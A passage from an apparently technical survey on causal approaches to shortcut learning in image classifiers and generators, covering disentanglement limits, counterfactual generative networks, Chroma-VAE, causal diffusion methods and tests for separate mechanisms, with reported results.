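Schölkopf gives the example of storks and birth rates, which are correlated across European countries. Storks might bring babies, babies might attract storks, or economic development might affect both. The correlation is consistent with all three explanations.

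A generative classifier has the same problem. It learns p(y) and p(x|y), but their product is the same joint distribution as p(x) times p(y|x). Learning p(x|y) therefore doesn't show that the label came first.

### Breaking the tie

Interventions are the most direct remedy, but photograph collections rarely include any. Data from several environments can partly replace them. Suppose a second collection has only 20% waterbirds, while each kind of bird still has its usual background 90% of the time. In this collection, 69% of the pictures with water show a waterbird, down from 90%. If the bird causes the background, only the frequency of waterbirds has changed. If the background causes the bird, both the frequency of water and the chance of each bird given the background must have changed, so the first explanation is simpler. But a collector who threw away most of the waterbird pictures at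 random would produce the same numbers whatever had caused the correlation, so one also needs to know something about how the environments differ.

Restricting the form of the relationship can also help separate cause from effect. For example, adding uniform noise to a cause gave a simple rule in only one direction. The restriction doesn't help with these two binary variables because, in both directions, one variable equals the other except for an independent 10% chance of a mismatch.

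With three or more variables, patterns of independence can rule out some causal graphs. For example, camera quality and time of day may be unrelated overall but related among equally bright photographs, since a bright picture taken at night suggests a good camera. Brightness is then probably an effect of both. Often, though, people supply the causal structure from common knowledge, such as that painting a forest behind a duck does not change its species.

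### What unlabelled images cannot reveal

All this assumes that the variables are already known, but an image gives only pixel values. Researchers have tried to recover factors such as size and brightness from unlabelled images by learning a disentangled representation, in which changing one factor changes only one number. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that this is impossible in general without assumptions about both the model and the data.

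Let size a and brightness b be independent Gaussian variables with a variance of 1, and define

u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (a − b)/√2

The mixtures u and v are also independent Gaussian variables with a variance of 1. A generator that starts from u and v can undo the mixing and produce the same images with the same frequencies. Yet changing the size alone changes both u and v. Someone who sees only the images cannot tell which pair generated them, even with unlimited data. The theorem extends this to any set of two or more independent factors with a probability density.

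*A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that real images may have structure that favours the right factors, so a method could still succeed on a particular dataset. But when Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven datasets, the random seed and the settings seemed to matter more than the method. They found no way to pick out the good models without labels for the factors.

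A class label supplies one factor. Among the waterbirds, a class-conditional model can still mix up pose, lighting and background.

### Generating shape, texture and background separately

A plain class-conditional model learns only the total of the earlier sum over backgrounds, Σ_b p(b|y) p(x|y,b). A model that learned the two factors separately could replace p(b|y) with the overall frequency of each background:

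p(x|do(y)) = Σ_b p(b) p(x|y,b)

Here do(y) means that someone sets the bird. The formula holds if the bird does not cause the background and nothing else links the bird to the rest of the picture. With this replacement, the forest behind the earlier bird with blurred feet would no longer count against "waterbird".

Sauer and Geiger (2021), in *Counterfactual Generative Networks*, built an image generator with separate parts. One network produces a mask m for the object's shape, another its texture f, and a third the background b. A fixed rule combines them at each pixel:

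x = m f + (1 − m) b

During training, the shape, texture and background networks all receive the same class label. Afterwards each can receive a different label, so together they can produce an image of an ostrich with a strawberry's texture on an underwater background. Sauer and Geiger then train an ordinary discriminative classifier on these counterfactual images and real ones to predict the label given to the shape network.

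They tested this on handwritten digits whose colours or textures were correlated with the label in training but random in the test. Chance accuracy is 10%.

| Training | Coloured digits | Coloured digits and backgrounds | Textured digits and backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 35.9% | 10.3% | 10.1% |
| With images from an ordinary generator | 40.7% | 10.8% | 10.4% |
| Invariant risk minimization, 2 environments | 59.8% | 67.7% | 11.3% |
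| Invariant risk minimization, 5 environments | – | 78.9% | 76.8% |
| With counterfactual images | 95.1% | 89.0% | 85.7% |

The ordinary generator barely helped, presumably because its images repeated the correlation. More environments helped a great deal on the textured digits. The counterfactual images did best, but Sauer and Geiger had decided in advance that shape was the core feature. Training on the texture network's label instead would have taught the classifier to rely on texture.

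For ImageNet, the method also needed a pretrained image generator and a network trained on 10,553 images to find the main object. A classifier output trained on the shape labels had a shape bias of 55%, compared with 21% for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 57% for the model that Jaini and colleagues trained with added noise. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, the difference in accuracy between backgrounds that suit the object's class and random ones fell from 7.3 points to 3.3. Most of that reduction came from a 2.8-point fall in accuracy on suitable backgrounds, while accuracy on random ones rose by only 1.2 points.

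The survey *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023) criticises the method as computationally demanding and hard to generalise. The first criticism seems overstated, since training took 12 hours on one consumer graphics card once the pretrained parts were available. The second is fair, because Sauer and Geiger acknowledge that the method assumes one object in front of a distinct background, which medical images often lack.

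### A variable for manipulations

Zhang, Zhang and Li (2020), in *A Causal View on Robustness of Neural Networks*, kept the generative classifier and added causes to it:

p(x, y, z, m) = p(y) p(z) p(m) p(x|y,z,m)

For a handwritten digit, z stands for the writer's style and m for manipulations such as shifting the image. Training requires class labels and labels for which images are unmanipulated (m = 0). At test time, the model can adapt the parts that handle m to unlabelled, shifted images, while the parts for the digit and the style stay fixed. As little as 1% of the shifted test data was enough for this adaptation.

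Without this adaptation, the model handled vertical shifts only slightly better than a discriminative network. Adaptation made it clearly better, though the comparison was uneven because the discriminative network did not adapt. The model also resisted adversarial attacks better, but it was less accurate on unaltered photographs. It distinguished aeroplanes from frogs with 88.9% accuracy, compared with 95.6% for a discriminative network.

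None of these image tests involved a shortcut, because the shifts did not depend on which digit the image showed. Zhang and colleagues leave manipulations that depend on the class to future work. A background that correlates with the species is one such manipulation.

### Modelling only the effects

For tasks that mix causes and effects, such as predicting a disease from risk factors and symptoms, von Kügelgen, Mey and Loog (2019), in *Semi-Generative Modelling*, model the symptoms but not how common the risk factors are:

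p(disease, symptoms | risk factors) = p(disease | risk factors) p(symptoms | disease)

Suppose 20% of smokers and 5% of non-smokers have the disease, and 80% of people with it cough, as do 20% of those without. A smoker who coughs then has a 50% chance of having the disease, and a non-smoker who coughs has a 17% chance. These figures stay the same in a region with more smokers. Unlabelled patients still add information, because their cough rates can be compared with the model's predictions of 32% for smokers and 23% for non-smokers.

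The method needs a few labelled examples, unlabelled ones from the new region, and a known causal graph in which risk factors affect symptoms only through the disease. On a synthetic lung cancer dataset with eight labelled examples, adding 256 unlabelled ones cut the error from 23.2% to 20.8%. On real protein measurements, the method was more accurate than the others with four labelled examples, but methods that didn't use the causal structure were more accurate with 16. Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest that a confounder in the protein data may have violated their assumptions.

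### Isolating a simple shortcut

*Chroma-VAE* relies on the assumption that the shortcut is the simplest feature that predicts the label, rather than on a causal graph. Its first classifier uses only a small part of the autoencoder's latent code, so the shortcut should end up in that part if the assumption holds. A second classifier uses the rest of the code.

Training requires class labels but not group labels. Developers can use group labels to choose the settings, or inspect partly reconstructed images if they know what the shortcut looks like.

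One experiment includes a direct comparison with plain class-conditional training. The task was to recognise blond hair. In the training data, 90% of the blond faces had a small blue patch, and none of the non-blond faces did.

| Method | Patch on blond faces | No patches | Patch on other faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 99.8% | 90.9% | 4.5% |
| Class-conditional autoencoder | 93.5% | 61.2% | 4.0% |
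| *Chroma-VAE* | 95.6% | 91.8% | 87.2% |

The class-conditional model failed as badly as the ordinary classifier when the patch appeared on other faces. Even a perfect model of the training distribution would misclassify those faces, because the patch appeared only on blond people in training. The plain model was also a small autoencoder, much weaker than the diffusion models of Li and colleagues.

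When gender matched hair colour perfectly in the training data, *Chroma-VAE* reached 54.4% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 29.4% for the ordinary classifier. On chest X-rays from two sources with different rates of pneumonia, it raised worst-group accuracy from 10.3% to 57.8%, but average accuracy fell from 85.0% to 59.9%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

The method could also discard the wrong feature. If the core feature were simpler than the shortcut, the first classifier would probably learn it, and the second would learn the shortcut. The paper also concedes that a whole background, as in Waterbirds, may contain too much information for this approach.

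### Successors from 2025 and 2026

Recent work mostly adds causal structure to diffusion models, usually to control what they generate. Gaudi, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025), in *CoInD*, consider attributes that vary independently in the world and are each recognisable from the image. For a coloured digit, the model should then satisfy

p(digit, colour | x) = p(digit | x) p(colour | x)

They add a penalty for violating this relation, which requires labels for every attribute. To test the penalty, they combine the model's separate predictions for a digit and a colour and check whether the resulting image has both. Divergence measures how far the model departs from the relation and is zero when the relation holds.

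| Combinations in training | Divergence, ordinary | Divergence, with penalty | Correct images, ordinary | Correct images, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, equally common | 0.16 | 0.10 | 98.2% | 99.99% |
| All, unequally common | 0.30 | 0.15 | 86.1% | 99.95% |
| Only some | 2.75 | 1.17 | 7.4% | 52.4% |

The gains on real faces were less clear. After training without any smiling men, the model with the penalty produced one on 8.6% of direct requests, compared with 2.5% for the ordinary model. When the request combined "smiling" and "male" as separate conditions, the model with the penalty succeeded less often than the ordinary model (8.8% versus 10.6%), though its pictures were more realistic. *Compositional World Knowledge leads to High Utility Synthetic data* (2025) reports that ordinary diffusion models added features such as beards when prompted for blond women, a combination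 missing from their training data.

Sakurai and Yamanishi (2026), in *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in Conditional Diffusion Models via Doubly Robust Target Correction*, fine-tune an existing diffusion model, weighting each example by p(label)/p(label | attribute). In the collection at the start of this section, a waterbird in front of a forest would get a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and one in front of water 0.5/0.9 = 0.56. Classifiers trained on the resulting synthetic data had smaller differences between groups, for instance in false positive rates. The method needs attribute labels, some examples of every combination of label and attribute, and no hidden common causes. The weights make a limited network more accurate on rare combinations. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, they would not change the best noise prediction for a given label and attribute.

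Other methods edit images using a causal model of their attributes. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) recovers the noise that would generate a given picture, changes one attribute, recalculates the attributes that depend on it, and generates the picture again from the same noise. The text-to-image model stays frozen. *Leveraging Foundation Models for Causal Generative Modeling* (2026) also combines a causal model of concepts with diffusion. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) argues that text prompts cannot replace a causal model, because a prompt does not specify which attributes depend on which, and even small edits can cause spurious changes.

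### Testing for separate mechanisms

Changing the background while keeping the object fixed, as in the ImageNet test by Sauer and Geiger, shows how much a classifier depends on the background. But even a perfect score would not establish that the classifier has separate mechanisms for object and background, since a classifier that had learned nothing about backgrounds would also pass.

Generating new combinations is more informative, but the result depends on how the combination is specified. Gaudi and colleagues trained the ordinary model on all combinations in unequal numbers. It produced the requested digit and colour 99.98% of the time when given the pair directly, but only 86.1% of the time when its separate predictions for digit and colour were combined, so it had learned the pairs without fully learning each attribute separately. Such tests also need a reliable classifier to check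 the generated images, because one trained on equally biased images could respond to the shortcut instead of the attribute.

*Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (2026) tests current image generators with prompts that contradict ordinary facts. The generators scored substantially lower on these prompts than on factual ones, and lower still when the prompt did not state what the result should look like. But a model can fail this test by misunderstanding the prompt, so a low score alone does not show that its mechanisms are entangled.

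A stricter test would be to change one mechanism and check which parts of the model need retraining. If photographers start photographing both kinds of bird equally often against water and forest, only p(b|y) changes. A model with separate mechanisms should recover its accuracy when researchers update only that part, but a plain class-conditional model has no such part to update. The adaptation by Zhang and colleagues is a limited version of this test that covers only manipulations unrelated to the class.

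They also ran a useful control on synthetic data by giving their model the wrong causal graph. If a model did equally well with a badly wrong graph, the graph would not be the reason for its robustness. With one pair of variables swapped, the model did about as well as with the right graph, but with more swaps its robustness dropped significantly.
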